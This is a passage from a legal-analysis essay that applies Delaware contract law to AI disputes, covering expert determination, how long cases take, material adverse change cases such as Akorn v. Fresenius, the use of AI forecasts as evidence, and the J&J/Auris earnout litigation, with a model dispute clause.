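Many contracts also allow a challenge for "manifest error", which is narrower than it sounds. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *AM Buyer LLC v. Argosy Investment Partners IV, L.P* (2025), an accountant had apparently confused two invoices while calculating an earnout. The mistake was not manifest, because the sellers would have earned the maximum payment without it. For the same reason, an AI tester's result would survive a challenge if the tester wrongly marked a few fields and reported 96.2 percent instead of 96.0, against a target of 95.

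English law has a similar basic rule. MacGregor and Maclay (2017), two accountants, write that British precedents make an expert's determination final except for fraud or manifest error, and that the expert may not have to give reasons. English courts will also set a result aside if the expert materially departed from instructions. In *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade* (2001), inspectors measured the density of a fuel cargo by a newer and more accurate method than the one in the contract. The Court of Appeal held that their result did not bind the parties. An AI expert who replaces an outdated benchmark with a better one without both sides' consent risks the same outcome.

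An expert's determination is also harder to enforce than an arbitration award. Courts can confirm an award and enforce it like a judgment, and more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which they recognise foreign awards. If the loser ignores an expert's determination, the winner normally has to sue for breach of contract.

### Scores for experts, meanings for judges

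A quick process makes sense only for a narrow question. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (Strine, 2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business for an initial price of zero and then claimed almost $2 billion through the contract's price adjustment. Most of the claim depended on the argument that the seller's past accounts had broken accounting rules, although the contract barred nearly all claims of that kind after the sale. Westinghouse wanted an independent auditor to decide the claim within 30 days, on written submissions alone. The Delaware Supreme Court refused, and Strine wrote that parties can risk having an expert decide in such a "blinkered, rapid manner" only because the adjustment covers a short period and uses accounting methods they have already agreed on.

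*Second Run v. 1WorldSync*, decided in April 2026, is closer to an AI dispute. The buyer of a software business owed an earnout based on "annual recurring revenue" and left out some revenue from add-ons and from products with a free basic version. It argued that the accountants should settle the dispute because it was about calculation. According to Pierson Ferdinand's *Calculation Or Interpretation?* (2026), the judge disagreed because the sellers were disputing which kinds of revenue counted, not the arithmetic. The definition was ambiguous, and it was up to the court to interpret it.

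Claims about conduct also stay in court. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* describes another 2026 case, in which sellers alleged that a buyer had let a customer pay late to make the revenue miss the earnout deadline. An accountant can establish when the money arrived, but has no special skill in finding out why it was late.

An expert can still interpret some words. According to Sidley, Laster reasoned in *ArchKey* that the closer a term is to an expert's own field, the more likely the expert is to be able to interpret it without a judge's help. (He interpreted "past practices" himself, as past accounting practices, and left the accountant to decide whether the buyer's figures were consistent with them.) By the same reasoning, an AI expert should be able to decide what "held-out data" means (normally, examples kept out of training).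 With a technical-sounding term like "human-level", the parties would probably be arguing about which humans they had in mind, and a machine learning researcher knows no more about that than a judge does.

An expert is suited to deciding whether a model scored 80 percent, but not whether it is the kind of system the parties meant. However, measuring the score can also require interpreting the contract. Suppose a contract sets a target of 80 percent but does not mention the number of attempts, and the model scores 74 percent with one attempt and 83 percent with five. An expert who allows only one attempt has interpreted the contract while appearing only to measure the model. Under *Terrell*, a Delaware judge could decide the number of attempts afresh.

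The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2025 would have faced both questions, since it could not verify AGI without deciding what the term meant. If its members had sat as experts under Delaware law, a court would probably have accepted their test results but formed its own view of the definition. If they had sat as arbitrators, their decisions on both questions would have been final.

Splitting a case this way has drawbacks. A generalist judge may misunderstand a technical term that any engineer would recognise, and the parties may have to pay for two proceedings. In *Georgia Security Solutions v. NewCBN*, decided in August 2026, a judge kept the legal claims about a $6 million earnout and left the accountant to do the calculation afterwards. Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that such split proceedings bring the delay and uncertainty that parties hire accountants to avoid. Parties also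 still sue over where the boundary lies. Rennie (2026), a Delaware judge who ruled on another earnout in July, called the case law "emerging".

### How long cases take

The table counts from the filing of the lawsuit or, for the expert determination, from the expert's appointment.

| Dispute | Start | First decision | Later rulings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akorn v. Fresenius (abandoned merger) | April 2018 | October 2018 | Appeal decided December 2018 | 7½ months |
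| Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson (earnout) | October 2020 | September 2024 | Appeal decided January 2026 | 63 months |
| Fortis v. Krafton (earnout) | July 2025 | March 2026 | First decision left the money claims for a second phase | 8 months to the first decision |
| Musk v. OpenAI (federal case) | August 2024 | May 2026 | Musk said he would appeal | 21 months to the first decision |
| Northern Data and Riot (expert determination) | March 2023 | June 2023 | Court ruled on a challenge in June 2025 | 12 weeks for the expert, 26 months with the challenge |

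The expert was by far the quickest, but the twelve weeks exclude the delay before his appointment. In *Northern Data AG v. Riot Platforms, Inc* (Will, 2025), the seller of a data centre company objected to the buyer's figures in September 2021. The parties took almost 18 months to appoint an expert, and did so only after the buyer sued to force an appointment. The expert then ruled for the buyer on four contested items. Two years later, the court upheld his rulings on two of them, worth about $22 million, and overturned the other two, worth about $4 million, because they raised legal claims that he had no authority to decide.

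A short deadline in a contract does not guarantee a quick decision. The Stillfront contract gave the accountant 30 days, but he issued the award about 16 months after his firm's appointment, following a lengthy exchange of documents. The Supreme Court ruled more than four years after the sellers first sued. In *Penton*, the parties litigated for over seven months to learn what the accountants could read. These examples probably make expert determination look worse than it is, because courts don't write about disputes in which both sides accept the expert's answer.

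AI can change a great deal in that time. Suppose that the leading models' score on some measure of ability doubles every three months. Over t months it would grow by a factor of

2^(t/3).

A twelve-month case would span four doublings, a factor of 16. The 21 months of Musk v. OpenAI would give a factor of 128, and the Johnson & Johnson case a factor of about two million, though such a rate is unlikely to last for five years. Rapid progress in one skill may also be a poor guide to progress in another, such as reading invoices. Still, a court that takes a year or more will often rule on a model that its developer has already replaced.

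Whether that matters depends on what the court has to decide. The invoice model's performance on 31 March will not change, so progress in AI does not affect who should win, although the delay may make that performance harder to prove. But progress can make an order about the future out of date. Suppose the regulator blocks a release because an amateur could use the model to attack a power network, and a court upholds the ban a year later. By then the developer may have fixed the problem, or its next model may be more dangerous in ways that the order does not cover. A judge can reduce this risk by naming the version that the order applies to, setting a date for a new test and letting either side return to court if the facts change.

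### Faster procedures

Courts can move quickly. Akorn reached trial eleven weeks after it sued. The Court of Chancery will expedite a case if the plaintiff has a plausible claim and faces a real threat of harm that money could not repair later. A customer who only wants a refund will rarely qualify. The prospect of an early trial can bring about a settlement. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October, and he closed the deal that month. But expedited cases are expensive, because large teams of lawyers have to do a year's work in a few weeks. Eleven weeks would allow time for a careful evaluation and a reply from the other side's expert, though perhaps not for a second round of tests if the experts disagree about elicitation.

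An interim order preserves the current situation until the final decision. American federal judges ask whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side and what the public interest requires. Such an order can stop a developer from withdrawing a service or deleting a disputed model while the case continues. However, the judge has to predict the result from limited evidence, and in a fast-moving market a six-month ban on a product may by itself give the applicant all it needs. Musk asked for an interim order against OpenAI's restructuring. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered him an expedited trial, which began about a year later.

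Several arbitral institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator before the full tribunal exists. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, appointment normally takes about two days, and the emergency arbitrator should rule within 15 days of receiving the file. But the order cannot bind outsiders such as a cloud provider, and courts in some countries may not enforce it.

At the start of many large construction projects, the parties appoint a standing dispute board of one or three neutral engineers or lawyers. Its members visit the site regularly and read the progress reports, so they already know the project when a dispute arises. Under the widely used FIDIC contracts, the board normally has 84 days to decide, and the parties must comply with its decision at once, even if one of them intends to take the dispute to arbitration.

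This would suit a long AI contract in which the model changes every few months. A board could keep a secret set of test invoices, run it on each release and settle small disputes before they accumulate. The parties would have to pay a retainer even if they never disagreed, which makes no sense for a small purchase. Board members may also grow reluctant to admit they approved a bad release. It may be hard to find qualified people who will turn down work from both companies for several years.

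Final-offer arbitration, best known from salary disputes in American baseball, saves time by narrowing the choice. Each side proposes a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of them. Suppose the logistics company demands a refund of $900,000, the developer offers $200,000, and the arbitrator thinks $500,000 is fair. The developer wins because its figure is closer. If the company had asked for $700,000, it would have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, and many disputes settle before the hearing.

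The method works for disputes over amounts of money, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model can do something, because the arbitrator would have to choose between two claims that might both be wrong. The contract in Wallace's case used a less strict version, in which the accountant could choose only a value between the two sides' figures.

### A clause that divides the work

Wachtell Lipton advises drafters to state whether the decision-maker is an expert or an arbitrator, which terms that person may interpret, what remedies are available, and who decides whether a dispute falls within the decision-maker's authority. The model clause below does this for the invoice contract. It sends legal questions to a private arbitrator instead of a court, which keeps the case confidential but gives up a normal appeal. A buyer who wants a public precedent, or who fears a mistake that can't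 be corrected, would do better to name a court instead.

Paragraph 5 covers cases where the model's score depends on how a disputed term is read. The expert scores the model under both sides' readings, so nobody has to repeat the test after the arbitrator chooses one. Running a model twice over 1,000 invoices costs very little compared with a second proceeding. Lawyers would still need to adapt the wording to the governing law.

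1. A testing expert, acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator, will decide what percentage of fields the 1 March release extracts correctly under the test in Schedule A. The expert may interpret the technical terms listed in Schedule B, but no other part of this contract.
2. The developer will give the expert access to the release and its recorded settings. Each party may make one written submission and one reply. The expert will give a decision with reasons within 30 days of receiving access.
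3. The expert's score binds both parties unless there was fraud, a manifest error or a material departure from Schedule A.
4. A sole arbitrator, sitting under the rules of [named institution], will decide all other disputes, including what this contract means, whether a question belongs to the expert, whether a party acted in bad faith and what remedy is due.
5. If the parties disagree about the meaning of Schedule A, the expert will report a score under each party's reading without waiting for the arbitrator. The arbitrator will then decide which reading is correct.
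6. If the developer owes a refund and the parties cannot agree on the amount, each will propose one figure and the arbitrator will choose between them.
7. Either party may ask a court for an urgent interim order, for help in obtaining evidence from an outsider, or for enforcement of a decision under this clause.
8. An order about future performance must name the release that it covers. It will lapse after six months unless a new test under Schedule A supports its renewal.

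## Setting the threshold and the burden of proof: material adverse change cases

A contract can name the right decision-maker without saying how bad a result must be to have legal consequences. Judges have long faced this problem in abandoned mergers. Large company sales often close months after signing because regulators and shareholders have to approve them, and the target's business may collapse in the meantime. If the buyer then relies on a material adverse change clause to withdraw, the court has to decide how much damage is enough and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

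### How the clause divides the risk

The contract between the drug makers Akorn and Fresenius contained a typical material adverse change clause. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Laster (2018) explains how it works.

Under the contract's general test, the buyer can refuse to complete if an event has had, or "would reasonably be expected to have", a material adverse effect on the target's business, results or financial condition. The contract defines a material adverse effect as something that has a material adverse effect, and most contracts are equally circular. Lawyers find it hard to agree on a number, and a vague clause encourages the parties to renegotiate the price instead of risking a loss in court. But a monetary threshold can work. Laster cites a Texas case in which the court enforced one after the target's second-largest customer tried to cancel orders.

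A list of exceptions then moves some risks to the buyer. In Akorn's contract, the exceptions included changes that generally affected the industry or the economy, new laws, wars, natural disasters and the effects of announcing the deal. A fall in the share price or a missed forecast didn't itself count as a material adverse change, although its cause might.

Finally, the clause returns part of the risk to the seller. If an industry-wide or economic change hurts the target more than others in its industry, the court can count the excess. For example, if drug prices fall and the average manufacturer loses 10 percent of its revenue while the target loses 35 percent, the buyer can rely on the extra 25 percentage points.

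The usual justification is that a seller knows its own business best and is better placed to prevent its problems, while neither side can prevent a recession.

### Large and lasting harm

In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the chicken producer Tyson tried to abandon its purchase of IBP, a beef producer whose quarterly earnings had fallen by 64 percent. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, ordered Tyson to complete the deal. He held that the harm must threaten the company's overall earning power for a significant time, and that "a short-term hiccup in earnings should not suffice". Much of IBP's decline came from a familiar cycle in the meat trade and a harsh winter, and its results improved in the spring. Strine still called the case close, and he thought it significant that Tyson had offered no expert evidence of how much value or earning potential IBP had lost.

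In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), a dispute between two chemical companies, the court confirmed that the buyer bears the burden of proof and that the harm should normally be measured "in years rather than months". The court compared each period with the same period a year earlier, to remove seasonal effects. Huntsman's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) fell 3 percent in 2007, and even the buyer's forecast for 2008 was only 11 percent below the 2007 figure, so the buyer lost.

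Under *Hexion*, the buyer only has to meet the preponderance standard of proof. The burden is still "heavy", as the court called it, because the buyer has to prove a large loss that will probably last for years.

No percentage settles the matter. A leading treatise, which Laster cites, observes that most courts found a material adverse change where profits fell by 40 percent or more. Contract wording can also lower the threshold. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Materiality Scrape Meets the Absence of Changes Representation* (2026) describes *JanCo v. ISS*, a dispute over the sale of a cleaning business. One clause told the court to disregard words such as "material" when deciding whether the seller had broken its promises. The court inserted the circular definition, deleted "material" and was left with a promise that nothing adverse had happened at all. (The buyer proved a breach but recovered nothing,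 partly because the contract excluded the kind of loss it claimed.)

### Akorn v. Fresenius

Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, valuing its shares at about $4.3 billion. Akorn reaffirmed its financial forecasts on the day the companies announced the deal. Its results then collapsed. The table shows the change from the same quarter a year earlier. A fall of more than 100 percent means a profit had become a loss.

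| | Q2 2017 | Q3 2017 | Q4 2017 | Q1 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −29% | −29% | −34% | −27% |
| Operating income | −84% | −89% | −292% | −134% |
| Earnings per share | −96% | −105% | −300% | −170% |

Akorn blamed "industry headwinds", such as pressure on drug prices and faster approval of generic drugs. Laster found more specific causes, namely new competitors in the markets for Akorn's three top products and the loss of an important contract. He saw no reason to think that the competitors would leave or that Akorn would regain the contract. Even if the causes had been industry-wide, Akorn had suffered disproportionately. Fresenius's economist, Daniel Fischel, showed that stock analysts had cut their forecasts of Akorn's EBITDA for 2018 to 2020 by 63 to 67 percent, but those for similar companies by only 11 to 15 percent.

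Akorn also argued that Fresenius knew about these risks when it signed. Laster replied that the clause did not exclude foreseeable events, and that a court should not add an exception the parties had left out.

The collapse in earnings was enough to let Fresenius refuse to complete the deal. It also won on a separate ground that is closer to an AI dispute because it concerned the reliability of test data.

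#### The fight over laboratory data

In late 2017 Fresenius received anonymous letters about Akorn's laboratories. Akorn had promised in the contract that it complied with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, which require a drug maker to record failed tests as well as successful ones and to track who changes the data. At Akorn's plant in Decatur, Illinois, any employee could alter or delete electronic records, and the company had not used the software feature that would have revealed it. The FDA also forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it succeeds and recording only the success. An AI developer does much the same if it runs a benchmark twenty times and reports only the best score.

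Both sides called experts. Fresenius's consultants had found serious, systemic gaps at all four Akorn sites they visited. A former FDA official with 46 years' experience in the field testified that he had rarely seen problems on such a scale.

Akorn's expert, Zena Kaufman, argued that the problems were normal for the industry. She had compared the types of violation at Akorn with those in published FDA documents about other companies. But she had not visited any of Akorn's sites, had never carried out a data integrity audit, and admitted that some of the problems were new to her. Laster was not persuaded that her method could show how serious or widespread the violations were. Akorn's own consultants also undermined her argument by finding two critical cases of manipulated data and over 200 other major deficiencies in eight applications for drugs already on sale.

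The FDA requires a company to prove that its data is reliable, and Akorn could no longer do so. It therefore faced years of repeated tests and delayed approvals, whatever the quality of its drugs, so Laster did not have to decide whether any drug was unsafe.

An AI company with unreliable evaluation records is in a similar position only if a regulator or the company's customers insist on reliable ones. Otherwise, unreliable records leave the model's ability uncertain but don't by themselves show that the company has lost value.

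#### From bad data to a share of the price

To decide whether the defect was material, Laster needed to know what it would cost. The estimates were very far apart.

| Source | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Akorn | A limited review finds no further problems | $44 million |
| Fresenius | Akorn redevelops its 24 leading products and stops selling them until it has reliable data | $254 million in costs, plus up to $1.9 billion in lost value |
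| Rajiv Gokhale, a valuation expert | Akorn's cash flows arrive 18 months late | $604 million |
| Rajiv Gokhale | Akorn's cash flows arrive two years late | $808 million |
| Laster | Some of the products need new data | About $900 million |

Laster treated Akorn's figure as a best case and Fresenius's as a worst case. He wrote that ideally he would have run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with different assumptions. Without them, he settled on $900 million, which he placed near the midpoint of the two sides' estimates. (The average of the two totals is closer to $1.1 billion.) The share of Akorn's value was therefore

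$900 million ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 21 percent.

Neither side had given Laster evidence on whether a loss of that size would matter to a reasonable buyer. He relied mainly on the trial record and his own "intuition and experience". He then checked the result against rough comparisons, such as the 20 percent fall in share prices that investors call a bear market, and the 15 percent average price cut when buyers claim a material adverse change and then renegotiate. He acknowledged that none of these comparisons was directly applicable, and warned readers not to treat any percentage as a rule.

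This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the judge had to supply both the final estimate and the standard for judging it. But he showed each step, so a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. With an estimate of $1.1 billion, for example, the loss would have been about 26 percent, and Fresenius would still have won. An expert who testifies that an AI system is defective should estimate how long a repair would take and what it would cost, so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

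*Analyzing Akorn* (Bookout and Micheletti, 2018) calls the case the first in which a Delaware court upheld the termination of a merger for a material adverse effect. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision. The trial court's opinion runs to 246 pages. The parties produced 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions (sworn interviews before trial), and seven experts and nine other witnesses testified over five days. Few disputes over AI systems will involve enough money to pay for such a record.

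### When harm may not last

*Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019) began with a similar discovery. Boston Scientific had agreed to buy Channel, which was developing a device to treat heavy menstrual bleeding. Channel's head of quality had falsified records as part of a scheme to steal about $2.6 million from the company, and some of the false documents had reached the FDA. But Channel reported the fraud and proposed a plan to redo the affected work. The FDA accepted the plan before Boston Scientific withdrew, and approved the device in 2019, within the contract's deadline. The judge found that Boston Scientific had not shown that a material adverse effect would reasonably be expected, and ordered it to complete the purchase.

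Channel and Akorn both had falsified data. Channel could repair its evidence quickly and satisfy the regulator, but Akorn's problems were so widespread that nobody knew which of its results to trust.

*Bardy v. Hill-Rom* (2021) depended on how long the harm would last. Hill-Rom had agreed to buy Bardy, the maker of a wearable heart monitor. Two weeks later, a contractor for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, set a payment rate for the device more than 86 percent below its earlier level. The judge held that Hill-Rom had not proved that the low rate would last for years. The contractor had already raised it somewhat before trial. He also found that the cut came within an exception for changes in healthcare law, and that it had not affected Bardy disproportionately, because the only comparable company, iRhythm, had received the same cut.

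### Two lost customers

A court more recently found a material adverse effect in a fraud suit over a completed sale. The founder of Paragon Metals sold the company to an investment group in 2018 and promised that it had suffered no such effect. According to McCarter & English's *Lack of Justifiable Reliance as the Deciding Factor in M&A Fraud Claims*, the buyers alleged that he had concealed warnings that two of its largest customers, ZF and FCA, would cut or change their business. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms That Imperfect Due Diligence Does Not Bar* reports that orders fell sharply after the sale and the buyers had to put in another $37 million.

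In August 2025 a Delaware trial court found the founder's promise false. According to the DealLawyers blog post *M&A Fraud* (Jenkins, 2026), the court reasoned that the changes with those two customers made it reasonably likely that the company would default on the loans that financed its purchase, and face bankruptcy. The Delaware Supreme Court left this finding in place in July 2026 because the founder had not challenged it on appeal.

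That makes *Paragon Metals v. Smith* a weak precedent, since no appeal judge reviewed the reasoning. It also fits awkwardly with *Akorn*, where Laster looked at the target on its own and ignored any savings the merger might bring Fresenius. The *Paragon* court, by contrast, took account of debt that came with the purchase. If other courts follow *Paragon*, a fairly small loss of business could count as a material adverse change when the target has borrowed heavily.

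A specific promise is often easier to enforce than a general one. In July 2026 another Delaware judge dismissed an insurance claim that relied on a promise of no material adverse effect, but let one proceed that relied on a promise about top customers, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Superior Court Sustains Breach Of RWI Contract Claim Against Insurer* (2026). A buyer who worries about AI could ask the seller to promise that no major customer has said it plans to replace the product with an AI model.

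### A software company loses its market

No court appears to have decided whether competition from AI was a material adverse change. The question matters commercially. In February 2026, Reuters' *Analysis-Software selloff is disrupting some M&A and IPO deals, US bankers say* (2026) reported that a fall in software shares had disrupted company sales and stock market listings. Investors disagreed about the cause. The president of the investment firm Blackstone said the firm had reviewed its holdings to see which were most exposed to AI, while the founder of Vista, another large investor, told his clients AI would enhance software, not replace it.

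One software dispute, over Verisk's $2.35 billion purchase of AccuLynx, did reach judgment that August, but it concerned antitrust approval (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Chancery Invalidates Buyer Termination And Orders Specific Performance*, 2026).

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $4 billion for a company that sells bookkeeping software. The company has quarterly revenue of $200 million and costs of $150 million, for a profit of $50 million. Soon after signing, a new frontier model can do the same bookkeeping from photographs of receipts. For the next two quarters, the company's revenue is only $140 million, 30 percent less than a year earlier. It cuts its costs to $140 million, but this only lets it break even. The contract contains the same clause as Akorn's.

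Revenue has fallen about as much as Akorn's did. Profits have fallen by 100 percent, far more than the 40 percent in the treatise. The buyer should win on the size of the decline if the losses continue.

**Duration.** Two bad quarters do not prove a lasting decline. The company used to earn $200 million a year. Ignoring growth and interest, the buyer loses roughly that amount for each year without profit. A loss equal to Akorn's 21 percent would be $840 million, so it would take

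$840 million ÷ $200 million = 4.2 years

to reach it. If customers return after a year, the buyer has lost 5 percent of the price. If they never return, it has lost most of what it paid for.

The seller will argue that the exception for industry-wide changes applies because frontier models affect the whole industry. The buyer will answer that, as in *Akorn*, a new competitor has taken customers from one company's main product. Both arguments are reasonable. But a general-purpose model may compete with thousands of software products at once, while a generic drug threatens only the makers of that drug, so the model looks more like the beef cycle in *IBP*.

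**Disproportion.** If the exception applies, the result depends on which companies are compared. For example, revenue might fall by 3 percent across all software companies but by 26 percent among those that sell bookkeeping software.

| Comparison group | Average fall | Target's excess | Lost annual revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software companies | 3% | 27 points | $216 million |
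| Bookkeeping software companies | 26% | 4 points | $32 million |

The buyer has a strong case under the first comparison and almost none under the second. Akorn's clause referred to others in "the industry" without naming them. This caused little trouble at trial because Fischel used a group that Akorn's own bank had chosen, and Akorn's expert proposed no alternative. A better clause would list the comparison companies and specify whether a new AI model counts as an industry-wide change.

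### Forecasts of AI progress as evidence

A judge has to form some view of future AI to decide how long the bookkeeping company's losses will last. Faster progress could help or hurt the buyer's case. Better and cheaper models may take the company's remaining customers, but the company might also build one into its own product and win some customers back.

Forecasters have a poor record on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

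| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |
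| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts about business were much more accurate than those about mathematics. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. This is somewhat encouraging for a court, because the buyer of the bookkeeping company needs to predict sales rather than test scores. But none of these forecasts concerned a single company's customers, whose behavior is probably harder to predict than economy-wide totals.

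Progress can also fall short of forecasts, so a judge can't correct the error by assuming that it will always beat them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very rapid progress. They later revised that estimate to about 75 percent.

Short-term forecasts of AI progress can be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, against an actual result of 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. But a material adverse change case needs a forecast for several years, and over that period a small error in the predicted rate of progress becomes a large error in the predicted result.

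AI systems may become useful expert forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions. Researchers still need to learn how well AI systems handle conditional questions. The bookkeeping dispute depends on several of these, such as how many customers would return if the company added a frontier model to its product.

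A judge should therefore give little weight to a single-number forecast of AI progress. A range is more useful, because if the company would lose its market under both slow and fast progress, the judge does not need to choose between them. If the outcome depends on how fast AI progresses, the judge should look for evidence closer to the business, such as cancelled contracts, customers' stated reasons for leaving, and trials of the company's own AI product. Laster had evidence of this kind in a full year of results, management's own explanation and analysts' revised estimates, so he could make his finding on duration without predicting the future of medicine.

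An expert who offers a forecast should have to disclose earlier ones so that the court can check them. According to Todd, executives at AI companies were the most accurate group, but many have a financial interest in persuading people that AI will replace existing software.

### When neither side can prove its case

The burden of proof carries over easily to AI disputes because it lets a court decide a case without resolving a question on which researchers disagree. If the judge cannot tell whether the bookkeeping customers will return, the buyer has failed to prove lasting harm and must pay the $4 billion.

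One objection is that this favors the seller, who does not have to prove anything. The seller can simply insist that AI is unpredictable, and the more unpredictable it is, the stronger the seller's position. The seller also has the best evidence, since it knows which customers have complained and how well its own AI product works. Over many deals, some buyers would have to pay for businesses that really had lost their market.

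This objection is strong, but the parties know the rule when they sign. A buyer can offer less, ask for a numerical threshold, or make the seller prove that a fall in revenue is temporary. It can also insist on access to the seller's records before completion. Fresenius had such access and used it to uncover much of the evidence that won its case.

Courts could also divide the burden of proof more evenly. In a footnote, Laster suggested that the buyer should prove the decline, the seller should prove that an exception applies, and the buyer should then prove any disproportionate effect. He didn't need this scheme to decide *Akorn*, so it is not binding, but it would suit AI cases because doubt about whether a new model had affected the whole industry would count against the seller, who wants to rely on the exception.

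A decision based on the burden of proof is also weak evidence about the technology. If the bookkeeping buyer loses, the court has found only that the buyer did not prove lasting harm. That judgment would not be fair grounds for accusing the model's developer of exaggerating what its model can do. In a different dispute about the same model, the burden may fall on the other side, as it does under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act.

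## Deciding whether a technical milestone was met: earnout cases

An earnout makes part of the price of a company depend on its later results. It addresses the risk that the company's technology will turn out worse than the seller expects, which is a more ordinary worry than the one a material adverse change clause covers, that the company will collapse before the sale closes.

Suppose a start-up's founders think their coding model has an 80 percent chance of reaching a target within a year, and the buyer thinks the chance is 30 percent. They will struggle to agree on a fixed price. The buyer can instead promise to pay $100 million if the model reaches the target. The founders value that promise at about $80 million, and the buyer expects it to cost about $30 million on average. Both sides think they have done well, so they can sign the deal without agreeing on the model's chances.

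The buyer runs the company during the earnout period. Will (2024), in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, notes that a seller who accepts an earnout gives up control of the business and risks losing the payment, and may refuse one unless the buyer makes promises about what it will do. Laster remarked in a 2009 case that an earnout often turns a disagreement about price into a later lawsuit about the result.

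In that lawsuit the court has to decide whether the technology reached the milestone. If it did not, the court asks whether the buyer tried as hard as it had promised and, if not, what would have happened if it had. Nobody can check what a team of engineers would have achieved in a year they spent on something else the way they can check whether a regulator approved a device by a certain date.

### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

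In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a medical robotics start-up. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if ten milestones were met. Eight required the FDA to clear one of Auris's robots for particular procedures by a set date, and two required a certain level of sales. Auris had two robots: Monarch, which steers a thin scope through the lungs, and iPlatform, a six-armed machine for abdominal surgery. J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders.

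The contract required "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on the appeal, explains that this meant J&J had to follow its own usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. Lawyers call such a standard inward-facing because it compares the buyer with itself, while an outward-facing standard compares it with similar companies. Inward-facing standards usually favour buyers, but this one was based on how an industry leader treats its priority products. J&J also promised not to take the cost of the earnout into account or do anything with the intention of avoiding it.

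Within days of completing the purchase, J&J began Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a robot J&J had been developing for years. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both machines. iPlatform was a prototype only months old. Auris took more than 80 people off their normal work to prepare it, and patched the software with what one account called "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire". Both robots completed all seven procedures, and J&J judged iPlatform more promising.

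Project Manhattan was an impressive demonstration of what iPlatform could do, but it did not count toward the contract's milestones, which required FDA clearance. Its procedures were much harder than those Auris had planned to submit first, so preparing for them delayed the milestones. Will held that the project alone broke J&J's promise.

J&J then decided to combine the two robots and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. When the chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the value improved once he considered what would happen to the contingent payment. J&J also insisted on a complex stomach operation for the first FDA application, although Auris had negotiated the milestone so that it could start with simple operations. J&J had imposed nothing like this on Velys, its orthopaedic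 robot and the only comparable priority product.

On appeal, J&J relied on ten factors that the contract let it consider, including profitability and competition. LeGrow held that they let J&J choose among reasonable routes to a milestone, but not pursue other business goals that would predictably prevent the milestone from being met. J&J also pointed out that it had spent $2.25 billion on the programme. The courts answered that much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects, and that a large budget is not the same as effort towards the milestone.

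An honest attempt that failed did not break the promise. For one of the Monarch milestones, J&J tried to persuade the FDA that it did not need another clinical trial. The FDA disagreed, and the lost time helped make the deadline impossible to meet. Will found these efforts flawed but reasonable, since J&J had been trying to reach the milestone.

### The milestone that the regulator closed off

The largest regulatory payment, $400 million, was due if iPlatform obtained a "510(k) premarket notification" for two abdominal procedures by the end of 2021. A 510(k) is the FDA's quicker route, open to a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019, four months after the sale, the FDA announced that first-generation surgical robots such as iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. They would need "De Novo" review, which is for new kinds of device and normally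 takes longer and requires more data.

The change made little practical difference for iPlatform, because the FDA had already asked for clinical data and J&J's staff expected a delay of about 60 days, well within the five months Auris had allowed for surprises. Will therefore relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty Delaware law implies in every contract, which courts occasionally use to fill gaps. She held that J&J should have sought De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent to a 510(k).

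The Supreme Court reversed this part of her decision. LeGrow wrote that the covenant covers only events the parties could not have anticipated, and that an unlikely event can still be foreseeable. The FDA had told Auris in October 2018 that it was unclear whether the 510(k) route was appropriate, and before the parties signed, it had publicly announced plans to reform that route. De Novo review already existed, and the parties could have written "or any successor or alternative pathway". They named only the 510(k), so the condition was not met.

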